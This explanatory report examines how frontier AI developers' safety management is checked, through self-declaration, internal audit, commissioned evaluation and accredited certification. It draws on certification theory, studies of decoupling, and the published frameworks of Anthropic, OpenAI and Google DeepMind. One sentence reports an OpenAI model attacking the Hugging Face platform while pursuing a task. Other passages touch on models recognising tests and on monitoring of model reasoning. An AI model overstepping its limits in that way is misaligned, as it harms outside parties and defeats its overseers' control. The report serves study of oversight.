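# Internal and external certification of AI developers' safety management

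## What safety management, audit and certification mean

An AI company's safety management is its own mix of policies, roles, tests, decision rules and records for trying to keep its advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The company can check this mix itself or have an outside organisation examine it in an external audit. Sometimes a formal statement follows that the company meets certain criteria. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) calls such a statement certification and allows that the company itself may issue it.

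The question of who should do the checking has become pressing for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which sets that cut-off, argues that users, insurers, investors and governments live with the consequences of these systems but have little ability to scrutinise how companies build them.

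### What a developer's safety management consists of

The most visible part of a developer's safety management is its frontier safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and the safeguards it will apply when it finds them. Developers have published these since September 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. The dangers covered most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Eleven frameworks describe how the company will keep thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. All twelve cover protections for released models,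 some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine give conditions for calling off a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven address how to test a model hard enough to bring out its full abilities.

These are counts of what companies wrote down. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) judges that implementation can be mixed.

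Much of the daily practice behind the document happens before any release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the work into three stages. During research, the company confines models to isolated computing environments. Once its staff start using a model, the company tests whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended and monitors what it does. After public release, the company focuses more on misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

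OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is an example of the decisions that safety management governs. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI tested the unreleased Astra and found its cybersecurity capabilities so strong that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before release. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold because, with the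 right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and its release required stronger safeguards.

To judge whether the safeguards are strong enough, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders then reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to top management, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. (The details may change, since OpenAI was looking to revise the framework in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.) OpenAI's own people set the threshold, ran the first tests and decide what "sufficiently" means. An outsider who wants to know whether the process worked as written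 has to trust them or have someone else check.

### The ladder of checks

Other industries have a settled vocabulary for audit and certification, developed largely for goods that cross borders. The reference text is *Conformity assessment* (2020), from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write technical standards. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for NIST, the US standards institute, explains the same ideas in plainer language. The possible checks on an AI developer can be put in a rough order, and with most steps along it the company loses some control over the checking.

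Self-declaration is the lowest level. A company examines its own work and announces the result, with no outside check beforehand. Carnahan and Phelps note that suppliers generally use declarations where a failure would do little damage, where there are suitable penalties for selling faulty goods, or where faulty goods can be taken off the market. Frontier AI fits the first condition badly, since developers' own frameworks deal with weapons and cyberattacks. Still, a developer that announces it has followed its framework, without outside confirmation, is making a self-declaration.

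In an internal audit, employees who are independent of the teams under examination check whether the safety controls work and report to senior management or the board. The company is still checking itself. This is true even if it hires a consultant to do the audit, because the ISO/IEC definitions treat an outside body that acts for the company and under its control as the company itself.

In a commissioned external review, a developer invites an outside organisation, the evaluator, to test a model or review a risk assessment on terms the developer has agreed to. Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Under these contracts, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues call the standards for such reviews nascent, so no particular body checks the evaluator.

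An evaluator's report differs from a certificate. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish testing, which gathers evidence, from the statement that something meets a standard. An evaluator may find that a model can break into a certain type of network, but judging whether the developer manages that ability acceptably requires a standard. Brundage and colleagues reserve "audit" for the fuller exercise, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

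Accredited certification adds a published standard and oversight of the certifier. A certification body with no stake in the developer audits the developer against the standard, issues the certificate and keeps checking that it still holds. An accreditation body examines whether the certifier is competent and impartial. At the top, this system also relies largely on self-declaration. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies declare their own conformity with the standard for accreditors, though they may also assess one another.

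Certificates have two other limits. First, a certificate covers only what the standard covers. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard for a coffee pot's cord that ignores the heating element does not help buyers who want to know that the pot is electrically safe. Second, certifiers vary, and it is hard to decide how strict to be with them. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a UK government blog post, warns that too high a bar for accreditation could shut out new firms with better methods, while a "race to the bottom" among certifiers could produce unfounded certificates and undermine trust in the sound ones.

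The last step is government inspection, in which officials check the company under public authority, as the US Department of Agriculture does when it inspects meat and poultry products for labelling and packaging. A government can also delegate checks, as the US Federal Communications Commission does when it approves private certifiers for radio transmitters and requires them to keep sampling products and to report to it every year. The nearest early example in frontier AI is pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems which developers then fixed. ISO/IEC group a consumer-protection regulator with purchasers, as a body that represents users' interests, rather than treating it as a neutral third party.

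The ladder is ordered by independence, not quality, and more independent assessors often know less. Brundage and colleagues write that in today's assessments, a company's own statements may draw on deep inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders who are free of the conflict of interest often lack the access to assess the risk. An internal auditor who can read every log may well learn more than a certifier who spends a few days on the policy documents, but the public has less reason to believe the internal auditor.

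### Five roles in one developer's case

Cihon and colleagues split certification into five roles. The object is the product, process, person or organisation being certified. The applicant controls the object and seeks the certificate. The assessor examines whether the object meets the criteria, and the certifier issues the statement that it does. The audience is whoever relies on that statement. One organisation may fill several roles, and in self-certification the applicant is also the certifier.

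To help keep the roles apart, the table compares OpenAI's Astra decision with an invented alternative in which OpenAI seeks an accredited certificate for its safety management.

| Role | The Astra decision, 2026 | An imagined accredited certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The Astra model and its safeguards | OpenAI's safety management |
| Applicant | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Assessor | OpenAI's testers and Safety Advisory Group, plus the government agencies and independent organisations it planned to ask | Auditors from the certification body |
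| Certifier | OpenAI's leadership | The certification body, under an accreditor's supervision |
| Audience | Customers, governments, the public | Customers, governments, the public |

In the Astra column, outsiders appear among the assessors but not as certifier. Other organisations may supply evidence about what the model can do, but the conclusion that it is safe enough to release belongs to OpenAI. In the terms of Cihon and colleagues that comes close to self-certification, which they say creates a conflict of interest that audits and liability rules can sometimes address. (ISO/IEC would call it a declaration, since they keep the word "certification" for independent parties.)

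The object also differs between the columns. A certificate for a model covers one product at one time, while a certificate for safety management covers the process that will also produce the next model. Cihon and colleagues surveyed seven AI certification programmes and proposals in 2021 and found some for AI systems, some for individuals and some for whole organisations, but none for the process of developing AI. They pointed to early ISO work on an AI management standard, which has since become ISO/IEC 42001.

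### Why outsiders cannot see safety management

Audit and certification exist because outsiders know less than insiders about how a developer manages safety. Cihon and colleagues describe two problems this creates for anyone who deals with a supplier. The selection problem is finding a good supplier, and the monitoring problem is knowing whether it keeps to what it agreed. A hospital comparing two developers with similar-sounding frameworks faces the selection problem, then the monitoring problem once it has signed with one of them.

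How hard these problems are depends on what the outsider is trying to find out. Cihon and colleagues use the term credence attributes for qualities that outsiders can identify only through repeated observation or at great cost. Their examples include fairness, privacy protection across a wide range of settings, and safety against rare threats. A loan officer who asks an AI system about one applicant cannot tell from the answer whether the system treats ethnic groups alike, but someone who collects ten thousand answers can. An organised outside tester with enough patience and money can assess these qualities without the company's secrets.

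Potemkin attributes are worse because outsiders cannot identify them at all, however long they watch the product. The evidence exists only inside the company. The name alludes to the sham villages that Prince Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. Cihon and colleagues give as examples whether a developer followed its ethics principles when building a system and how extensively it tested the system before release.

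Customers cannot observe most of safety management by using a company's products. A customer who tries a thousand times to get a released model to help with a cyberattack will learn something about its safeguards, but not whether the testers pushed the model to its limits before they judged it, whether anyone on the advisory group objected, or how well the company guards the weights. Brundage and colleagues note that developers might use certain dangerous systems only internally, or open them only to selected clients, and no test of public products would reveal those.

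It would help if companies published more, but it probably wouldn't be enough. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or lets readers tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some secrecy is also legitimate, because a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would be useful to people trying to make one.

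Accidents sometimes reveal information about a developer's internal safety controls. Infosecurity Magazine reported that after an OpenAI model attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 while trying to complete a task, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation of its computing workloads and continuous security testing. Outsiders could infer from "stricter" that the earlier isolation had been less strict.

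A certifier can in principle assess both kinds of attribute, because it can collect many more observations than any single customer would and inspect what customers cannot see. Cihon and colleagues say that assessors should be qualified and independent, gather their own evidence rather than rely only on the applicant's paperwork, and reassess the company, because a single assessment goes out of date. If these conditions are not met, a company can hold the certificate without doing what it describes, which management researchers call decoupling.

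### Two motives, usually combined

The usual argument for keeping safety management internal is that it is more efficient, because a company's own staff know the systems, can look at everything and can act without waiting for an outsider. Supporters of external certification usually appeal to legitimacy, because customers, governments and the public have more reason to believe a company when someone independent vouches for it.

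Developers can combine internal and external checks, and usually do. OpenAI's plan for Astra paired internal tests with outside evaluations, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain some commitment to accountability, a category that covers both internal and external oversight. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more auditing than there is now, say that it complements internal safety practice and does not replace it. Auditors rely on that internal practice, since much of what they examine is what the company's own staff have tested, decided and recorded. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 also combines the two, with internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee over both, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*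 (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December.

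## Why firms adopt management systems: efficiency and legitimacy

Companies adopted ready-made systems for managing quality, pollution and workplace safety long before frontier AI existed, and researchers have studied why for about fifty years. An AI developer's safety management is the same kind of system, applied to the risks of AI.

The most obvious reason for a firm to adopt a management system is to solve an internal problem. A factory that ships too many faulty parts, for example, writes down its procedures, starts counting defects and keeps the system if the count falls. Managers who adopt a system for this reason don't need to impress outsiders and can drop any part that doesn't help.

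### Rational myths

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offered a different explanation for the spread of formal structure, meaning an organisation's departments, positions, programmes and rules. Older theories assumed that formal structure succeeds because it coordinates the work. But researchers who looked closely kept finding that staff broke rules, managers left decisions unimplemented and inspections were too vague to coordinate much. Meyer and Rowan asked why formal structure had spread so widely if it often did so little.

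They answered that modern societies share beliefs about what a properly run organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They called these beliefs rational myths. The beliefs are rational in form because they present a practice as the technical means to a goal, but people take them for granted without checking whether the practice works in a given organisation, though it may.

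An organisation that adopts the structures expected of it gains legitimacy, which brings money, staff and some protection from blame. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, a company needs a No Smoking sign to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it. In another, an econometric forecast reassures investors even if nobody reads or believes it, and managers can use it to show that they followed prudent procedures if the plan fails.

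Legitimacy matters more to an organisation when other people find it hard to judge what it produces. Customers and governments can inspect a car, and a bad one can be legally discredited, but it is much harder to discredit a high-school graduate. Schools therefore depend less on efficiency than carmakers do, and more on having the right kinds of teachers, courses and credentials.

Efficiency and legitimacy conflict because generally accepted rules don't always fit particular work. A mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit the students in the room. According to Meyer and Rowan, an organisation that depends on legitimacy and tries to align its work closely with its rules mostly creates a public record of its own inefficiency. They argue that it does better to let its work diverge from the rules, which they called decoupling. Staff then solve practical problems informally, and people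 inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, since committed employees often work behind the scenes to make things turn out well. But they predicted that such organisations would try to minimise inspection, by their own managers as well as by outsiders, because an inspection can expose the gap. They also thought outsiders often help hide the gap, as when accrediting agencies and boards of trustees accept credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with schools and hospitals but left the testing to others, suggesting, for instance, an experiment on whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections.

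### Three kinds of outside pressure

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. They argued that when managers each respond sensibly to uncertainty and constraint, their organisations often grow more similar, though not necessarily more efficient. They distinguished three pressures that cause this.

Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on. The two researchers saw this at WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut its government funding. The station felt pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. Certification provides clearer examples. In the 1990s Japanese firms needed certificates under ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, to export to Europe.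 *Motivational Factors for the Adoption of ISO 9001 Standards in Eastern Europe* (Georgiev and Georgiev, 2015) reports that by 2015 most Bulgarian government tenders admitted only firms with ISO 9001 and similar certificates.

Mimetic pressure pushes managers who are unsure what works to copy organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training carry the same ideas about good practice from employer to employer. Later researchers often use "normative" more loosely. *SMEs and Certified Management Standards* (Iatridis, Kuznetsov and Whyman, 2016) uses it for a manager's conviction that companies ought to behave responsibly, which is closer to a moral motive than to a pressure.

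### Early adopters and late ones

If firms adopt a practice for different reasons, the reasons should change as the practice spreads. The first adopters have no trend to follow, so they probably want it for what it does. Once most competitors have it, a firm without it starts to look negligent.

The best-known test is a 1997 study by Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, which combined a survey with archival records on more than 2,700 American hospitals. It examined total quality management, a method of continuous improvement that involves the whole workforce. Early adopters customised the programme and gained efficiency, while later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting the standard version. But hospitals chose when to adopt, so some early adopters may simply have been better at improving themselves.

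Iatridis and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 178 small and medium-sized firms in the region around Athens. Each firm held three certificates: ISO 9001, ISO 14001 for environmental management and OHSAS 18001 for health and safety at work. The managers in charge rated fourteen possible reasons for adoption from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how deeply each firm used the standards by asking how much staff use the documents in daily work and how much the documents' content changes when an external audit is coming.

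Firms that had adopted more recently gave more weight to pressure from customers and other companies, and to relations with the authorities and the community. Firms that had held the certificates longer gave more weight to efficiency and social responsibility, and reported deeper use. This fits the theory, but the link between motive and depth is weak. More outside pressure went with shallower use, with a correlation of about −0.21, so pressure accounts for only about 4% of the differences in depth. For the mimetic motives, the correlation was 0.04, which is practically zero.

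Recent adopters may also use a standard shallowly because they have had less time to make its procedures routine. The firms in this sample had held all three certificates for 4.7 years on average. ISO 9001 dates from 1987, so even the "early" firms mostly adopted that standard late.

### Inside certified factories

A questionnaire sent to the manager responsible for a standard can't reveal much about what happens on the factory floor. For *Corporate Greening through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) visited nine Canadian industrial sites that had held ISO 14001 certification for at least two years, including a bus factory, three paper mills and a mine. The study used 82 interviews with 21 environmental specialists, 31 managers and 30 employees. About a third of the interviewees had played no part in setting up the system, which is useful because the people who built it have reasons to praise it.

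At most of the sites, daily practice was somewhat detached from the written requirements, and employees had only a vague understanding of the system. Much of the activity around the certificate was ceremonial, meant to show conformity. Boiral interviewed about 50 employees of organisations with ISO 9000 certificates, away from their workplaces. About two-thirds of them went along with the standard ceremonially or disagreed with it.

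The nine sites show how this happens, but they are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how common it is among certified firms. Researchers now distinguish two forms of decoupling, and a certificate can hide either.

Symbol-substance decoupling means holding a certificate or policy without doing in practice what it says. For example, a paper mill might have a complete environmental manual but operators who don't know what is in it. Boiral found something close to this at several sites. Iatridis and colleagues tried to measure decoupling by asking about daily use and last-minute rewriting.

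Means-ends decoupling is harder to catch, because the organisation does what the certificate requires but doesn't achieve its purpose. Meyer and Rowan described the problem before it had this name, writing that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them. A doctor who follows accepted procedure has met the hospital's formal obligation even if the patient gets no better. Management standards can have the same problem because, as Iatridis and colleagues point out, they are standards for processes, and auditors compare a firm's management system with the requirements. So a factory can have the required system, follow it faithfully and pollute as much as before.

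### Why outside pressure tends to produce shallow adoption

A company that adopts a management system to fix its own problem benefits only once the problem shrinks. If it adopts the system because a customer demands the certificate, it gets the reward as soon as it is certified. Implementing the system more deeply then takes money and management time but brings in no more business unless the customer can see the difference, which it usually can't.

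The rules may also fit the firm badly. A firm that adopts a management system to solve its own problem chooses the parts it needs, while one that has to satisfy an outsider takes the standard version, including parts that make little sense for its work. Often the easiest response is to adopt those parts only on paper. Iatridis and colleagues add that firms that do this face few consequences, because voluntary standards have no central authority to punish violations. The researchers expect such schemes to weaken as more firms join.

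Pressure to adopt a standard does not always lead to shallow adoption. When Boiral asked managers and environmental specialists at several factories an open question about the main reasons for adopting ISO 14001, most answered that head office had asked for it. The motive appeared to come from the site itself only at the magnesium plant. Yet sites that complied rigorously with the standard often made real improvements, mostly technical and administrative. Head office's demand led some sites to fix things they might otherwise have left alone.

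### What managers report about their motives

Surveys usually sort motives into internal ones, such as better processes, and external ones, such as customer demands. Georgiev and Georgiev emailed a questionnaire to Bulgarian firms with ISO 9001 certificates and got 127 answers, a response rate of 13.4%. The most common main reason was a better company image and greater competitiveness (50 firms, 39.4%), followed by process improvement (37 firms, 29.1%). Overall, 49% of firms gave an external reason and 46% an internal one, a difference of about four firms.

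Georgiev and Georgiev also tabulated the main motives found in 31 earlier surveys from around the world. By a count of their table, 15 of the surveys found both internal and external motives, 11 found only external ones and 5 found only internal ones. This is fairly good evidence that the two kinds of motive often coexist.

The Bulgarian firms' reported benefits also only partly matched their reasons for adopting the standard. Image was the most common reason, but the most common benefit was better internal processes, which 46 firms named as the area where the standard had helped most. Only 28 named relations with clients. Some firms that wanted a better image seem to have got better processes. Overall, though, Georgiev and Georgiev found a moderate positive correlation between the kind of motive and the kind of benefit.

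Internal and external motives are harder to separate than the percentages suggest. Iatridis and colleagues treat higher sales as an internal efficiency motive, while Georgiev and Georgiev treat competitiveness as external. Their table of earlier surveys lists competitiveness as internal for a Dutch study and external for a Brazilian one. A firm that wants the certificate to win contracts could be counted in either group.

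Self-reports also depend on who answers. At the factories Boiral studied, almost nobody named environmental groups or governments as a reason for certification. Head office may have been passing on pressure from those groups without people at the sites seeing it. A survey of head offices might have produced different answers about the same certificates.

If Meyer and Rowan are right, efficiency is the respectable reason to give for adopting a management system, so a manager who adopted one to look modern has every incentive to say, and perhaps to believe, that the aim was better processes. In the Greek survey, managers rated efficiency 3.4 out of 5 on average and pressure from customers and other companies only 2.1. Iatridis and colleagues still conclude that outside pressure and imitation mainly drove adoption, relying more on how recent adopters differ from earlier ones than on the average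 answers. I think self-reports show which reasons managers recognise and are willing to give. They can't establish what a firm would have done without the pressure, and surveys of certified firms alone leave out firms that felt the same pressure and refused certification.

### How far the theory fits AI developers

Few studies directly examine AI developers' motives. The evidence from hospitals and factories also concerns programmes and standards that came from outside, whereas AI developers wrote their own frontier safety frameworks. Still, the theory's predictions can be compared with public information.

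Customers can't judge most of an AI developer's safety management, though they can judge fairly quickly whether its model writes good code, so the developer has to manage code quality by results. By Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, the developer therefore gains most from having the expected structures in safety management, such as a published framework, an advisory group and an outside evaluator.

The theory also predicts that developers' documents will resemble one another more than their practices do. METR's comparison shows that the documents have similar outlines but differ more on tightly binding commitments, such as conditions for halting development. However, developers who cared only about preventing harm would also write similar documents, because they face the same dangers and could sensibly copy a competitor's good ideas. Evidence about developers' practices would distinguish the two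 explanations, but outsiders have little of it.

Meyer and Rowan's prediction about inspection has somewhat more support. The contracts that Brundage and colleagues describe give developers much of the control over outside evaluations. An organisation that feared what an inspector might find would want that control, but so would one protecting trade secrets or details that could help someone build a weapon.

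OpenAI's pause on some of its Astra work is evidence that frameworks are not only for show, since a purely ceremonial policy would not normally delay a company's strongest product. However, OpenAI announced the decision publicly, and visible restraint earns legitimacy as well as reducing risk, so the motive remains unclear.

Both kinds of decoupling could occur at an AI developer, and they would call for different checks. If a framework promises a test before every release and a team skips it, that is symbol-substance decoupling, and an auditor who reads the records should find the missing test. If the team instead runs every promised test on time but never pushes the model hard enough to bring out its full abilities, the records would be complete but the results would understate the danger. Several of the frameworks that METR compared don't address how to avoid this.

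The prediction about early and late adopters remains largely untested for AI. A good test would compare the companies that published frameworks in 2023 with those that followed, asking, as with the Greek firms, whether staff consult the framework in daily work and how much of it they rewrite shortly before an external audit. The White House accord of September 2026 allows another test, because it commits its signatories to the same formal controls and audits. If the theory holds, the companies will have similar documented systems but differ in how often an auditor's finding changes what their engineers do.

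## How AI developers manage and check safety internally

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow much the same sequence of steps to manage their most serious risks. Each company names the dangerous abilities it worries about, tests its models for them, writes up the results, decides whether to go ahead and then watches what the model does. They differ more in who makes the decision and how much they have promised in advance.

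The documents change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, and most of the document goes back to 2023.

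### From threshold to release decision

A company sets a capability threshold to turn a general worry into a condition its staff can check. Anthropic has thresholds for AI systems that can help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, that can help with new kinds, that have enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and that can automate research.

The research threshold is the most elaborate. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates to double its usual rate and automation is a likely reason. For example, if developers use three times as much computing power in an ordinary year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

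Tests alone can't settle whether a company has crossed a threshold like this. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, since one judgement is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. Forecasts also matter because benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after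 the research behind them is over.

The results then go into a written safety case, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The developer may argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

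Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has much of this form. In the section on misalignment, where models pursue aims their developers did not intend, Anthropic defends eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, for instance if models recognise tests more often than it believes, and includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the assessment.

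Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, whether or not it releases a model. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Employees may therefore use a riskier model for weeks before the analysis is public.

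At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then send the decision, the report and their colleagues' criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models create anyway.

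At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, as OpenAI explained when it updated its Preparedness Framework. A board committee oversees the process, and under the framework the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind made internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, responsible for approving its response when a model neared a threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index's reviewers still found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives.

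Monitoring continues after the decision and, for models in internal use, begins before any release. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face. Programs sort a model's activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which analyse the model's reasoning, actions and tool use. OpenAI designed the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and to have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or its models.

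### The three lines model

Large companies, especially banks, often divide risk work among three groups, which the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the three lines model. The people who make and sell the product are responsible for its risks and run the everyday controls. Specialists in risk, security and compliance advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether both groups do their jobs and report to the board, so the managers they examine can't ignore the findings without the board knowing.

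In an AI company, the engineers who train a model and isolate it from the internet run the everyday controls. Risk specialists design the tests for dangerous abilities and advise on safeguards. They can't give an independent opinion of their own tests, so an internal auditor would do that. The auditor might compare the records of a past release with the commitments in the company's safety framework and report the results to the board.

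Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argued in 2023 that frontier AI developers need an internal audit function. He wrote that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, that developers struggle to prevent harm after release, and that they did not seem to follow established risk management practice. Internal auditors could find the controls that don't work and give directors a more accurate picture of the danger. Whistleblowers could also go to them. Schuett conceded that this might not be enough, but he thought companies should not skip such an obvious first step.

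Anthropic has some parts of this arrangement. It promises to regularly review how it implements its safety policy, though the policy does not specify who does this internal review. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on those reports. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but that review does not focus on whether the outcomes were good.

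Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, oversees its implementation and receives reports of breaches. In the three lines model, different people would do some of those jobs. Anthropic partly compensates by letting staff report breaches instead to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and by sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member.

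The position of safety specialists within a company can be uncertain. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because managers can reorganise a team without changing the published framework.

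### The case for keeping the work inside

Insiders can see more than almost any outsider. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Report. The public version may omit trade secrets, training details, personal information and anything that could help someone cause harm.

AI developers can also act quickly. OpenAI announced its pause on Astra work on 7 August. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had only reached the conclusion behind the pause on the previous night, after a few days of tests. By 18 August, it had also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

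Sometimes a company acts before there is a model to examine. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would delay training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. An outside tester could not have requested this delay based on a bad result, because the model did not exist yet. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

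Internal checks also make it easier to keep sensitive information secret, because each extra reader of a report could leak it. Anthropic applies this reasoning to its own staff. Until July 2026 it promised unredacted Risk Reports to all employees with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 people and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

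Finally, a company can correct its own rules faster than a standards committee or a legislature could. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. In one revision, it clarified whether "doubling" in the research threshold referred to AI progress or to researchers' productivity, which readers had found ambiguous.

Together these are good reasons for a developer to have strong internal safety management, but weaker reasons to rely on it alone. A company can grant outside evaluators access, for example. Amodei himself has called for evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies and for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, according to Mathur.

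Access and speed also help only if the company wants to find problems and judges its own results fairly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set in February 2026. It wanted an internal method for getting round its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that would match everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties on its biological safeguards that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October, ahead of the January 2027 target. The achievement may well be real, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

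### What happens when outsiders grade the frameworks

In a December 2025 study for the risk-management organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers published all 780 scores with quotations and reasons, so readers can check their judgement. They took the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using an earlier proposal that three of them had helped write.

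Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from its peers' frameworks would have scored 54%, which suggests that companies' choices explain some of the gap. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median company scored 20%.

Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most also had no executive risk officer. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail, and it scored 75%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. On external audit, G42 scored 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% and Cohere 25%, while Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each.

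These scores measure written promises, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. G42's 90% doesn't mean that an auditor has examined the company, and a developer that scored zero on internal audit may have auditors it didn't mention. Still, an outsider can't rely on a check that the company has never promised.

Several scores are now out of date. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind has updated its framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta and xAI have also updated their frameworks.

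The institute's own index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, and assesses what companies do as well as what they write. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the overall grades and those for the two areas closest to safety management.

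| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
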